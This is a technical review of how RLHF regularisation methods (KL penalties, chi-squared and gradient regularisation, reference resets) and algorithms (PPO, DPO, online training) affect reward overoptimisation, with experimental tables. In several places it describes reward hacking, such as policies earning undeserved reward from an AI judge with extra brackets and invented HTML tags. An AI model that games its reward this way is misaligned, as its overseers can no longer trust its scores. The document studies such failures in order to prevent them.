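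Miao and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare policies trained with InfoRM and with a standard reward model. The table gives the percentages of comparisons that InfoRM won and lost; the rest were ties.

| Policy and test | Against standard model, no KL penalty | Against standard model with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, helpfulness | 58.5 won, 13.9 lost | 64.4 won, 9.9 lost |
| Llama 2 7B, harmlessness | 63.6 won, 7.6 lost | 34.9 won, 28.4 lost |
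| Qwen 2.5 7B, helpfulness | 71.1 won, 13.4 lost | 62.1 won, 14.7 lost |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, harmlessness | 69.7 won, 5.9 lost | 29.7 won, 37.8 lost |

Without a KL penalty, InfoRM did much better than the standard reward model on every test. Adding the penalty brought the standard reward model close to InfoRM on harmlessness for Llama 2 and above it for Qwen 2.5. A simple restriction on the optimiser therefore achieved about as much as a better reward model on harmlessness, but not on helpfulness.

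The bottleneck also does not filter out a bias that the annotators share. If they consistently prefer longer answers, length predicts their choices, so a reward model that keeps whatever predicts those choices will also keep length.

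## What the KL penalty can and cannot do

The KL penalty guards against a reward model's mistakes on unfamiliar responses, but it penalizes every move away from the reference model, good or bad. A developer who raises β therefore loses some real improvements while avoiding some changes that only raise the reward model's score.

The KL penalty is also meant to limit problems that can occur even when the reward is accurate. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) mentions language drift, in which a model's text becomes less natural, and catastrophic forgetting, in which it loses skills it learned earlier. For example, if a program checks only the last line of a maths answer, the policy can get full reward even when its working is unreadable.

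The penalty also preserves some variety. The exact solution with the penalty can still give every response that the reference model could, though some become very rare. Without the penalty, the optimal policy always gives the response with the highest score.

The KL penalty is also used to steady training. PPO already limits how far one update can move the policy, but it measures that distance from a recent version of the policy, so many small updates can still add up to a large change. The KL penalty discourages this because it measures distance from the same reference model throughout training.

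### The 2022 sweep and a later test

Gao and colleagues tested the penalty in their gold-reward simulation by training policies with different values of β. The policy and the proxy reward model each had 1.2 billion parameters. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was about the same whatever the penalty. A penalty only made the gold score level off earlier, much like stopping an unpenalised run early.

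The KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence, as expected, since the exact solution to the penalised objective has the highest proxy score of any policy at the same divergence. The additional proxy reward brought no measurable gain in gold reward.

Gao and colleagues warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training. They also noticed that PPO's built-in limit on updates seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty, but they could not explain why.

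A later experiment was more favourable to the penalty. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained Qwen 2.5 models on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences and later judged how often each policy's answers beat reference answers:

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
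|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation, no KL penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The researchers used early stopping with every method, so the penalty should have added little if it were only another way to stop early. It raised the win rate by 4 to 9 percentage points. But they searched for the best strength of each form of regularisation, which gave the penalised runs an advantage. They repeated the whole procedure only for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. They also compared final win rates rather than scores at equal KL divergence, so the result doesn't directly contradict the 2022 finding.

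### A few enormous errors

A small KL divergence limits how much a policy changes on average, but it still allows a rare response to become many times more common. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) works out when this makes the penalty ineffective. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

Write the proxy reward as r̂ = u + Δ, where u is the target utility and Δ is the reward model's error. The answer depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

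e^(st) · P(Δ > t) → ∞ as t → ∞, for every s > 0

Kwa and colleagues prove that if proxy rewards are heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policy achieves any average proxy reward you like at any KL divergence above zero, however small. The proof constructs such a policy. Choose a high threshold t and raise the total probability of responses scoring above t to c/t, keeping their relative frequencies the same. Each of them scores more than t, so together they add at least about c to the average reward. The KL cost is roughly

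(c/t) · log[ (c/t) / P(r̂ > t) ]

With heavy tails, log[1/P(r̂ > t)] grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the cost approaches zero as t rises. The table shows this for c = 10, with one heavy tail and one light tail:

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL if P(r̂ > t) = 1/t³ | KL if P(r̂ > t) = e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |

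In the last row, the heavy-tailed policy behaves normally in 9,999 cases out of 10,000 and otherwise gives a response that the proxy reward vastly overrates. Its average proxy reward is at least 10 higher, yet the KL penalty is close to zero. If utility itself is light-tailed, such a small divergence can hardly change average utility, so the user gains almost nothing.

The exact solution from the start of this report also fails when proxy rewards are heavy-tailed. Z(x) is then infinite at every β, so the penalised objective has no maximum, and the outcome of training depends on the algorithm. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely both keep growing, in which case utility might still improve. They worry more about a fixed cap on KL, because a policy at the cap can still raise its proxy reward by making its rare exploits more extreme, and it may sacrifice ordinary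 quality to do so.

A language model with a length limit has finitely many possible responses, so its rewards can't strictly be heavy-tailed, but a few extremely large scores would have much the same effect. Capping the reward would prevent the problem but could hide real differences between very good responses.

The result is much better when errors are light-tailed and independent of utility. Kwa and colleagues prove that average utility then grows without limit as β approaches zero, as long as utility has no upper bound. They find a similar contrast between light and heavy tails when a developer keeps only responses that score above a threshold, so heavy tails are also a danger without a KL penalty.

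To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, Starling (7 billion parameters) and a smaller one (1.4 billion). Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, as did the smaller model's scores for random token strings. Starling's scores for random strings were harder to classify.

Random sampling rarely finds the most extreme responses, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling overrated. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary responses. Using it 1% of the time would raise average reward by only about 0.02 but add 13.35 to the KL divergence, because the reference model would almost never produce it. But the search covered a tiny part of the space of possible sequences, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed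 too.

The weakest part of the reassuring theorem is its assumption that errors are independent of utility. Kwa and colleagues point out that if this assumption held, light-tailed reward models should not show the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. They suspect that errors and utility are related, because optimising a policy for high errors may also produce features that make a response worse.

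Stricter selection can stop raising average utility even when errors average zero at every level of utility. In one of their examples, utility has a standard normal distribution. Responses with utility between −1 and 1 have normally distributed errors with a variance of 4, and all others have no error. Almost every response with a very high score comes from the first group, because large errors are more common than exceptionally high utility. Stricter selection therefore cannot push average utility above 1 in the long run.

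### Charging more for poorly covered responses

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL is too weak a penalty even without enormous errors. A short calculation shows why. Let ρ = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), the factor by which the policy has changed a response's probability. The average error on the policy's responses is the average of ρ · Δ on the reference model's responses, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

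|E_π[Δ]| ≤ √C(π) · √E_ref[Δ²], where C(π) = E_π[ρ]

The last factor is the reward model's typical error on responses like those in its training data. The coverage coefficient C(π) limits how much larger this error can become after optimisation.

Suppose a policy gives 10% probability to a response that the reference model produces once in a million attempts. Its KL divergence is about 1.1, and its coverage coefficient C(π) is about 10,000, so its average error could be 100 times the typical error. Picking the best of seven responses has a coverage coefficient of only 3.8, but its KL divergence is also about 1.1, so both policies receive about the same KL penalty despite the difference in risk.

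The chi-squared divergence, ½ · E_ref[(ρ − 1)²], equals (C(π) − 1)/2, so penalising it penalises poor coverage directly. Huang and colleagues add it to the KL penalty, because DPO's substitution doesn't work with chi-squared alone. Differentiating the combined objective, with the same β on both terms, gives

r(x, y) = β(ρ + log ρ) + a constant for each prompt

With the KL penalty alone, a response's reward equals β log ρ plus a constant, where ρ is the response's probability under the best policy divided by its probability under the reference model. Adding a χ² penalty changes the first term to β(ρ + log ρ), so χPO replaces log ρ with ρ + log ρ in the DPO loss, which takes one line of code. If a response's reward minus the constant equals 10β, the best policy makes the response about 22,000 times as likely as the reference model does under KL alone, but only about 7.9 times as likely under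 the combined penalty.

Huang and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons χPO needs to match a good policy depends on how well the data cover that policy. Earlier analyses of PPO and DPO in a simplified setting gave weaker guarantees, which depend on how well the data cover the worst-covered policy the model could represent. Huang and colleagues also show that a popular alternative, adding an ordinary imitation loss to DPO, doesn't provide the stronger guarantee.

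Some of the damage from overoptimisation on a fixed dataset comes from the algorithm relying on reward scores that the data poorly support, so a more cautious algorithm could do better with the same labels. However, the proof assumes that people follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which every choice reflects their true reward. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have the same guarantee for general preferences, which need not fit any reward score.

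### Moving the reference and avoiding sharp peaks

A reference reset keeps the KL penalty but periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy. Under the exact solution, resets should have the same effect as a smaller β. Each round multiplies probabilities by exp(r̂/β), so i rounds multiply them by exp(i · r̂/β), the same factor as a single round with β/i.

Experiments with real training gave a different result. Ackermann and colleagues trained summarisers with GRPO and graded them with a gold reward model. The percentages show how often their summaries beat human-written ones:

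| Model | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For Pythia 1B, they also tried a range of β values, and none matched the resets. The 2025 work on off-policy correction had also found a benefit from moving the reference, though a smaller one and in a single run. If two procedures have the same optimum but produce such different policies, at least one must not be reaching it, so the result depends on the path training takes as well as on the objective.

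The 2026 paper's explanation is that resets guide training towards flat regions, where small changes to the policy's parameters barely change its reward. The researchers measured how far reward fell under 32 random changes to the parameters. They also checked the proxy's accuracy on the policy's current responses against labels from the gold model. After each reset, the gradient (the direction and rate at which reward rises) grew and then shrank. As it shrank, the policy became less sensitive to the random changes and the proxy became more accurate on the policy's responses.

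Flatness should help if similar responses usually have similar quality. A proxy that gives one response a far higher score than its near neighbours is then probably wrong, and a policy in a flat region is less likely to depend on such a peak. Gradient regularisation seeks flat regions directly by maximising

J(π) − γ · ‖∇J(π)‖²

where J is here the expected proxy reward without a KL penalty, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, and γ sets the strength of the regularisation. In practice, the algorithm calculates the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, calculates the gradient again and uses the difference. In one set-up, this raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

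Gradient regularisation had the highest win rate at all three model sizes on AlpacaFarm. Across three complete runs at 1.5 billion parameters, it did best when the reward model was weak, while resets did slightly better with the most accurate one. We would expect this pattern if gradient regularisation works by avoiding reward errors.

The method's mathematical justification is less secure, because the proof treats responses as points in a continuous space, whereas text is made of discrete tokens. Ackermann and colleagues also acknowledge that a reward can be flat and still wrong. For instance, a general preference for padding might raise the scores of all long answers without creating a sharp peak for the method to avoid.

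### Lowering uncertain scores

The penalties above depend on the policy. Another approach changes the reward, so that a response scores lower when the reward model is unsure about it. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, start from a distribution p over the reward that a response might deserve. They then imagine an adversary who can replace p with a worse distribution q but must pay β · KL(q ‖ p) to do so. The adjusted reward is what remains after the adversary's best move:

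r̃ = min over q of { E_q[r] + β · KL(q ‖ p) } = −β log E_p[ e^(−r/β) ]

If p is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the adversary lowers the mean by σ²/β and pays σ²/(2β), which leaves

r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β)

Suppose response A's reward has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, while response B's has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.1. At β = 5, A scores 1.90 and B scores 1.49. At β = 0.5, A drops to 1.0 but B only to 1.4, so B now scores higher. A weaker KL penalty therefore comes with a larger deduction for uncertain rewards.

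Developers often estimate uncertainty by training several reward models, called an ensemble, and measuring how much they disagree. The general formula approaches the average of their scores when β is very large and the lowest score when β approaches zero. Both are common ways to combine the scores. Developers also already used the version with a variance, but they had to choose its coefficient by trial and error.

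Using the same β for the adversary and the KL penalty is convenient, but Hahami and colleagues say the two need not match. The minus sign comes from choosing to guard against the worst case. Averaging over the uncertainty by Bayes' rule instead is also coherent, and it changes the reward to μ + σ²/(2β), which favours uncertain responses.

The adjustment also needs a good estimate of the variance. With five reward models, the estimate has a relative error of about 71%. If the models were all trained on the same biased labels, they may also all give the same wrong score. The paper contains no experiments, so it shows how to turn uncertainty into a reward but not how much better the resulting policies would be.

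### Estimating the penalty correctly

Training cannot calculate KL over every possible text, so it estimates the divergence from sampled responses. For one sampled token, let ℓ = log(π/π_ref), the log of how much more likely the policy is than the reference model to choose it. Three common estimators are

K1 = ℓ, K2 = ℓ²/2, and K3 = e^(−ℓ) − 1 + ℓ

K1 and K3 both average to the true KL divergence when the responses come from the current policy, and K3 usually varies less. This does not guarantee the right gradient. Changing the policy alters both the estimate for each response and how often that response occurs. Subtracting the penalty from the reward accounts only for the change in frequency, while adding it to the training loss accounts only for the change in the estimate, because standard software doesn't differentiate through sampling.

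K1 in the loss is a striking example. Its average gradient is zero, because probabilities always sum to one. A developer who puts it there has added random noise instead of a penalty. Shah and colleagues compared four combinations:

| Estimator and place | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Wrong | Collapsed |
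| K3 in the loss | Wrong | Stable |

They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on maths problems. With K1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at three of the four penalty strengths they tried. Configurations with correct gradients produced models that performed better on maths and on university-level science questions outside the training task. In a separate set-up with responses from outdated versions of the policy, none of the four combinations had an exactly correct gradient, but a KL penalty could still stabilise training.

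GRPO popularised the use of K3 in the loss. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that, for each token, K3's average gradient is that of the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π). The intended penalty gives each sampled token a weight of ℓ, the log of π/π_ref, while K3 in the loss gives it a weight of 1 − e^(−ℓ). For a token that the policy has made 1,000 times more likely, the intended weight is 6.9 and the K3 weight is 0.999. The K3 weight never exceeds 1, however likely the token becomes. Relative to the intended penalty, K3 in the loss is therefore weakest on the tokens whose probability has risen most above the reference model's, which is the direction in which reward hacking would move them.

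Shah and colleagues used rewards that a program could check, so their results don't show whether this causes more hacking of learned rewards. It also can't explain the 2022 sweep, because Gao and colleagues added their penalty to the reward.

K2, by contrast, has the wrong average, but when it is used in the loss, its gradient is correct for each token, given the text before it. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) adds that even this gradient becomes biased when an older policy generated the responses. A developer who finds that a KL penalty doesn't help may therefore have tested a faulty version of it.

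### Does the penalty only narrow the search?

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues that KL control in any form does not correct errors in the reward, and that staying close to a reference model also blocks useful improvements. It proposes choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case regret across possible rewards, where regret is how much worse a policy does than the best policy under the same reward.

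Suppose the proxy's errors on a single prompt add up to at most δ in absolute size. The most damaging error puts all of δ on the response with the largest r̂ − δ · π(y|x), which is one that scores highly but that the policy seldom produces. The best defence is to spread probability over several high-scoring responses, and the algorithm adds a bonus to the reward to encourage this.

On a gold-reward benchmark, the method reached a peak score of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. A standard robust method, which maximises the worst-case reward itself, reached only 0.79, so too much pessimism can do more harm than ordinary overoptimisation. The new method has no explicit KL penalty, but it uses KL divergence to guide its adjustments to δ, because a policy that has moved further needs more protection.

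There is also a theoretical argument in favour of the penalty: it can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. It follows from the earlier derivation of the exact solution that optimising r̂ when the right reward is u leaves a shortfall of β · KL(π_r̂ ‖ π_u) in the penalised objective. For errors that are small compared with β, this is approximately

Var(Δ) / (2β)

The variance of the errors typically falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons, so with the penalty the shortfall does too. Without the penalty, the policy always gives the highest-scoring response, and the shortfall can be proportional to the error itself, which falls only as 1/√n. Cutting the shortfall to a tenth then takes 100 times as many comparisons, rather than 10 times as many.

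*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves results of this kind for both fixed datasets and continuing feedback. Over T rounds of feedback, the total shortfall grows with log T, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning it must grow at least as fast as √T in the worst case. The paper also shows that a developer can use the estimated preferences without correcting them for uncertainty.

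Wu and colleagues' result only seems to contradict Huang and colleagues' claim that the KL penalty is not enough by itself, because the two papers measure different things. Wu and colleagues count the penalty as part of the objective, so their measure leaves out the utility lost by staying near the reference model. For rewards between 0 and 1, their bound also contains a factor of e^(1/β), since the exact solution can multiply a response's probability by that much. The factor is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 485 million at β = 0.05. A strong KL penalty is therefore enough to keep the policy close to responses the data covers, but the guarantee soon becomes useless as the penalty weakens.

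As critics say, the KL penalty narrows the search, which is also why it reduces the amount of data needed. It can reduce estimation error when labels are scarce, but it also lowers the maximum possible gain. It cannot correct what the annotators favour, and a KL limit can even worsen the loss from pooling people's preferences. Wu and colleagues avoid that problem by assuming that the model can learn the true preferences.

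### Training without the penalty

Several developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards. Ackermann and colleagues cite the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples, and say the Kimi team kept it for stability. Dropping the penalty makes sense when a program can verify the answer, because a solution can be correct even if the reference model was unlikely to write it. Distance from that model is therefore a poor sign that something has gone wrong.

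Ackermann and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In one version, a rule checked the final answer. In the other, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model judged correctness on a scale of 1 to 5. The table gives true accuracy on the test questions:

| Method | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | AI judge, 0.5B | AI judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
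| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

When a rule gave the reward, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by about eight points and made almost no difference to the larger one. When an AI judge gave the reward, removing the penalty left the larger model far worse than before training. The judge was given the correct answer, yet the researchers saw policies earn undeserved reward by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags. A reward model trained on people's comparisons has no correct answer to check against, so it is even less protected against similar tricks.

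Regularisation can still help when rewards are rule-based. In a run on harder maths problems without regularisation, accuracy on the most difficult fifth of question categories fell from 15.2% after 250 steps to 14.3% after 1,000, while accuracy on the easiest fifth rose from 87.0% to 87.9%. With gradient regularisation, accuracy improved on both groups. The rule had marked every answer correctly, so the decline on difficult questions came from the training process rather than a mistaken reward.

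## How much the choice of training algorithm matters

With the comparisons and β fixed, a developer still has to choose a training algorithm. The popular algorithms differ mainly in whether they train on the policy's current responses or on a fixed dataset, and in whether they use the size of reward differences or only the ranking of responses.

### From comparisons to a policy

PPO, REINFORCE-style methods and GRPO are all policy-gradient methods. For each response that the policy generates, the algorithm estimates an advantage A, which is how far the reward exceeds what the policy usually earns on that prompt. The algorithm then moves the policy's parameters in the direction

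A · ∇ log π(y|x)

This makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

PPO trains an extra network, the value model, to predict how much reward to expect. It also reuses each batch of responses for several updates, so it needs a limit on how far those updates can go. Let ω be a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the policy generated it. For each token, PPO maximises

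min{ ω · A, clip(ω, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A }

where clip keeps ω between the two bounds. With ε = 0.2, PPO has no reason to keep raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage once it has gone up by 20%.

RLOO, a REINFORCE-style method, needs no value model. It samples several responses to a prompt and subtracts the average reward of the others from each one's reward. GRPO subtracts the whole group's average from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four responses have rewards of 3, 1, 1 and −1, RLOO gives them advantages of 2.67, 0, 0 and −2.67, while GRPO gives them 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41.

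DPO takes its responses from the dataset. Each update moves the parameters in the direction

β · σ(r_l − r_w) · [ ∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x) ]

where r_w and r_l are the rewards that the policy implies for the winner and the loser, β log(π/π_ref). The push is strongest on pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. Some of these pairs may contain responses that the policy would almost never give.

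Online DPO applies the same loss to new responses. The policy generates several responses to a prompt, an existing reward model ranks them, and the best and worst form a new pair (in the example, the responses with rewards of 3 and −1). Iterative DPO does this in a few large batches. Best-of-n sampling returns the highest-ranked response, the one with a reward of 3, without updating the policy.

If all four rewards were ten times smaller, RLOO's advantages would also be ten times smaller, but GRPO's advantages, online DPO's pair and the best-of-n choice would not change.

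### When DPO and two-stage RLHF agree

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that DPO and two-stage RLHF can arrive at the same policy. This requires both methods to use the same comparisons and optimise exactly, and the reward model must be able to represent the same set of rewards as the policy. When there is a reference model, the policy must also be able to represent the best solutions.

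The DPO loss is the reward model's loss with β log(π/π_ref) in place of the reward r. If the policy and the reward model can represent the same rewards, DPO and RLHF minimise the same function over the same set and find the same reward. Reinforcement learning then finds the optimal policy for that reward, which DPO has already found. This holds for any number of comparisons, however unrepresentative, because both methods would result in the same errors.

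A reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and generating new responses adds none. Two-stage RLHF, which trains a reward model and then optimises against it, therefore seems to use extra computation unnecessarily.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) seems to contradict this. It proves that the policies PPO can reach are a proper subset of those that minimise the DPO loss. In the paper's example, the reference model gives responses y₁ and y₂ half the time each and never gives y₃. The only comparison ranks y₁ above y₂. The DPO loss is then log(1 + [π(y₂)/π(y₁)]^β), which is at its minimum of zero whenever π(y₂) is zero. A policy that gives y₃ 90% of the time and y₁ otherwise therefore minimises the loss. PPO can't produce this policy, because the exact solution to its objective never gives a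 response that the reference model never gives.

The example depends on the reference model giving y₃ zero probability, but real language models give every text some probability. If the reference model gave y₃ 1% of the time, a reward model could still fit the data while scoring y₃ six units above y₁. At β = 1, exact reinforcement learning would then also give y₃ about 90% of the time. Where data are missing, both methods have many equally good fits, so the practical difference between them depends on which fit each one finds.

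Xu and colleagues also trained small networks on eight prompts with eight possible responses each. DPO raised the probability of one response from 11% to 23%, even though that response was missing from the data. The reward model also overrated responses that nobody had compared, but PPO kept them unlikely because its KL penalty acts on the responses it samples.

### PPO and DPO on the same tasks

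Xu and colleagues then compared the algorithms on larger models. They trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's comparisons of assistant answers and scored the results with a separate reward model. The average score was 0.532 before preference training, 0.611 after DPO, 0.678 after iterative DPO and 0.718 after PPO. Iterative DPO, which uses an existing reward model to score fresh responses, closed about 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, PPO's answers beat DPO's in 42% of comparisons, lost in 30% and tied in the rest.

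The gap was larger on a safety dataset. Starting from a model fine-tuned on unrelated instructions, PPO gave safe answers 99.5% of the time and DPO 55.4%. Fine-tuning the starting model on safe answers from the preference data raised DPO's rate to 71.8%, and removing pairs whose two responses were equally safe or unsafe raised it to 95.8%. Four rounds of iterative DPO reached 99.9%, but its answers were much less helpful than PPO's.

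The researchers also trained a 34-billion-parameter model to write programs, using test cases instead of a learned reward. The table shows the percentage of problems that each method solved within five attempts. Each row that adds a change to PPO also keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Method | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
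| Iterative DPO | 34.2 | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| Basic PPO | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| PPO with normalised advantages | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 |
| PPO with larger batches | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 |
| PPO with a moving reference model | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 |

On introductory problems, basic PPO did far worse than iterative DPO, but tuning raised PPO's score by 26 points and put it 10 points ahead. On the assistant task, the same changes raised PPO's score only from 0.706 to 0.718, and even basic PPO beat iterative DPO.

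Xu and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they say PPO won every time. With a 7-billion-parameter model, PPO solved 29.4% of introductory problems, against 30.0% for supervised fine-tuning alone. On another programming benchmark, ordinary DPO solved no problems and produced meaningless fragments of code, which looks more like a failed training run than a fair measure of the method. The coding experiments also took their reward from test cases, which are far more reliable than a reward model trained on human choices, so they can't show how large the gap between PPO and DPO would be in ordinary RLHF.

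Other comparisons give a different ranking. In the 2025 work on off-policy correction, DPO clearly beat standard PPO at summarising with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. Policy-gradient methods may differ less from one another, since GRPO peaked only slightly higher than PPO in the 2026 paper on Wasserstein robust optimisation.

### Online and offline training

PPO and DPO differ in several ways, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) changed only the source of the responses, using the IPO loss, a relative of DPO, for both offline and online training. A gold preference model with 11 billion parameters labelled four public datasets. The offline policy learned directly from these labels. The online policy learned from its own responses, which a smaller preference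 model trained on the same labels compared in pairs.

Online training gave better results than offline training at the same KL divergence and reached a higher peak on all four datasets. The gap was largest for summarisation and helpfulness. The researchers tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training, so the comparison, if anything, favoured the offline method.

They then tested whether online training does better simply because it covers more kinds of responses. They saved every pair from an online run and trained on those pairs in their original order, which reproduced the online result. When they shuffled the pairs, most of the advantage disappeared on every dataset except the one from Chatbot Arena, though a little shuffling did no harm. The same examples seem to help more when the policy trains on them while it still tends to give similar responses.

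Training on better responses did not close the gap between offline and online methods either. Tang and colleagues trained an offline policy on pairs of responses that the fully trained online policy generated and the gold model labelled, but the offline policy improved only slightly on its starting point. Offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model.

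The online policies wrote better answers than the offline policies, even though they were worse at identifying which of two answers was preferred. Offline policies picked the preferred answer in 60–70% of the recorded pairs, while online policies did slightly worse than chance. Among the offline policies, accuracy on these pairs did not predict the quality of their answers.

The researchers also replaced the loss with simple imitation of the winning response. Online training still did better than offline training, except on Chatbot Arena, but training on the shuffled data now worked about as well as the online run. The order of the pairs may therefore matter mainly when the loss also makes the losing response less likely. Larger policies, with up to 11 billion parameters, narrowed but did not close the gap between online and offline training.

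### Why a reward model helps if it adds no information

Swamy and colleagues studied the same question with Pythia models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, trained to summarise Reddit posts. They used the DPO loss for both online and offline training. The reward model started from the same checkpoint as the policy, was trained on the same comparisons and had only one extra layer. For online training, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, and the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest formed a new pair.

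Online training had the higher win rate with GPT-4o as the judge. The gap stayed at roughly 10–12 percentage points when the researchers varied the number of comparisons. A round of online training also improved policies already trained with offline DPO, without new human labels.

Both versions used the same kind of KL penalty, so a difference in regularisation could not explain the whole gap. Swamy and colleagues also tested whether extra samples make optimisation easier even if they contain no new information. They added prompts that nearly tripled the online training data, but the win rate barely changed.

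Another possibility was that reward models make better use of varied data than policies do. To test this, the researchers built a dataset entirely from the starting model's responses, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. A round of online training still improved the offline DPO policy, but online training from the starting model now only matched offline DPO. Replacing GPT-4o's labels with the reward model's therefore gave no advantage when the offline data already came from the starting model.

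The experiments did support the idea that separate reward models generalise better. An ordinary reward model predicted new comparisons more accurately than one whose score had to be a sum of token log-probabilities. The reward implied by DPO was the least accurate. The three ranked in the same order when used for best-of-n sampling with large n. But these results don't explain why models with the same starting point and data should generalise differently.

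Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that judging a summary is easier than writing one. A reward model may need only a fairly simple rule, while a policy has to choose every token so that the finished text satisfies that rule. If neural networks need less data to learn simpler functions, a reward model will get closer to the true preferences than DPO will. Reinforcement learning can then search for a policy that scores well on this reward. The equivalence proof no longer applies because the two models learn different rewards from limited data, even though they can represent the same ones.

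This account predicts that online training loses its advantage when judging is no easier than writing. In one test, the summaries were only two words long, and online training helped by about one percentage point at most. In another, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a particular human-written summary. To judge by this measure, a model has to know that summary, and it could then write it out. Online training gave no improvement in this test, although a second pass of offline DPO helped slightly.

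These tests fit the theory but don't rule out other explanations. There are far fewer two-word summaries than ordinary ones, so a fixed dataset also covers them better. A reward model that failed to learn ROUGE-L would provide little useful signal for online training, however hard it is to write a good summary. The theory also predicts that the gap will vanish with unlimited comparisons, but it did not shrink over the range the researchers tried.

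If the explanation is right, much of the gap between offline DPO and two-stage RLHF is estimation error. The choice of algorithm matters because one method learns more about people's preferences from the same labels.

### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but too much training can still make its policy worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained summarisers with DPO, IPO and SLiC, another method that learns directly from comparisons, at three model sizes and seven values of β. With every method, the summaries' win rate, as judged by GPT-4, first rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Runs with a weak KL penalty often peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data.

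The DPO loss helps explain how this can happen. Suppose the reference model gives each of two responses 10% of the time, and DPO cuts the preferred response to 5% and the rejected one to 0.5%. The preferred response is now ten times as likely as the rejected one, so at β = 1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.10. But 14.5% of the probability has moved to responses that nobody compared, and the loss doesn't depend on their quality.

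A model can improve even as the probability it assigns to winning responses falls. Developers usually fine-tune the reference model on those responses, so almost any change from that model makes them less likely. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, performance improved at first as these probabilities fell and declined only when they fell further.

IPO was less prone to overoptimisation. The DPO loss on a pair keeps falling as the gap between the two responses grows, whereas IPO minimises

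( β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] − 1 )²

This has a definite target. At β = 0.5, for example, training should stop widening the gap once the odds of the winner over the loser reach about 7.4 times their value under the reference model.

Model size also mattered. The 1-billion-parameter policy began to overoptimise almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter policy trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues found no such benefit when they enlarged the policy but kept the reward model fixed. The results are compatible because a larger DPO policy is also a larger implicit reward model.

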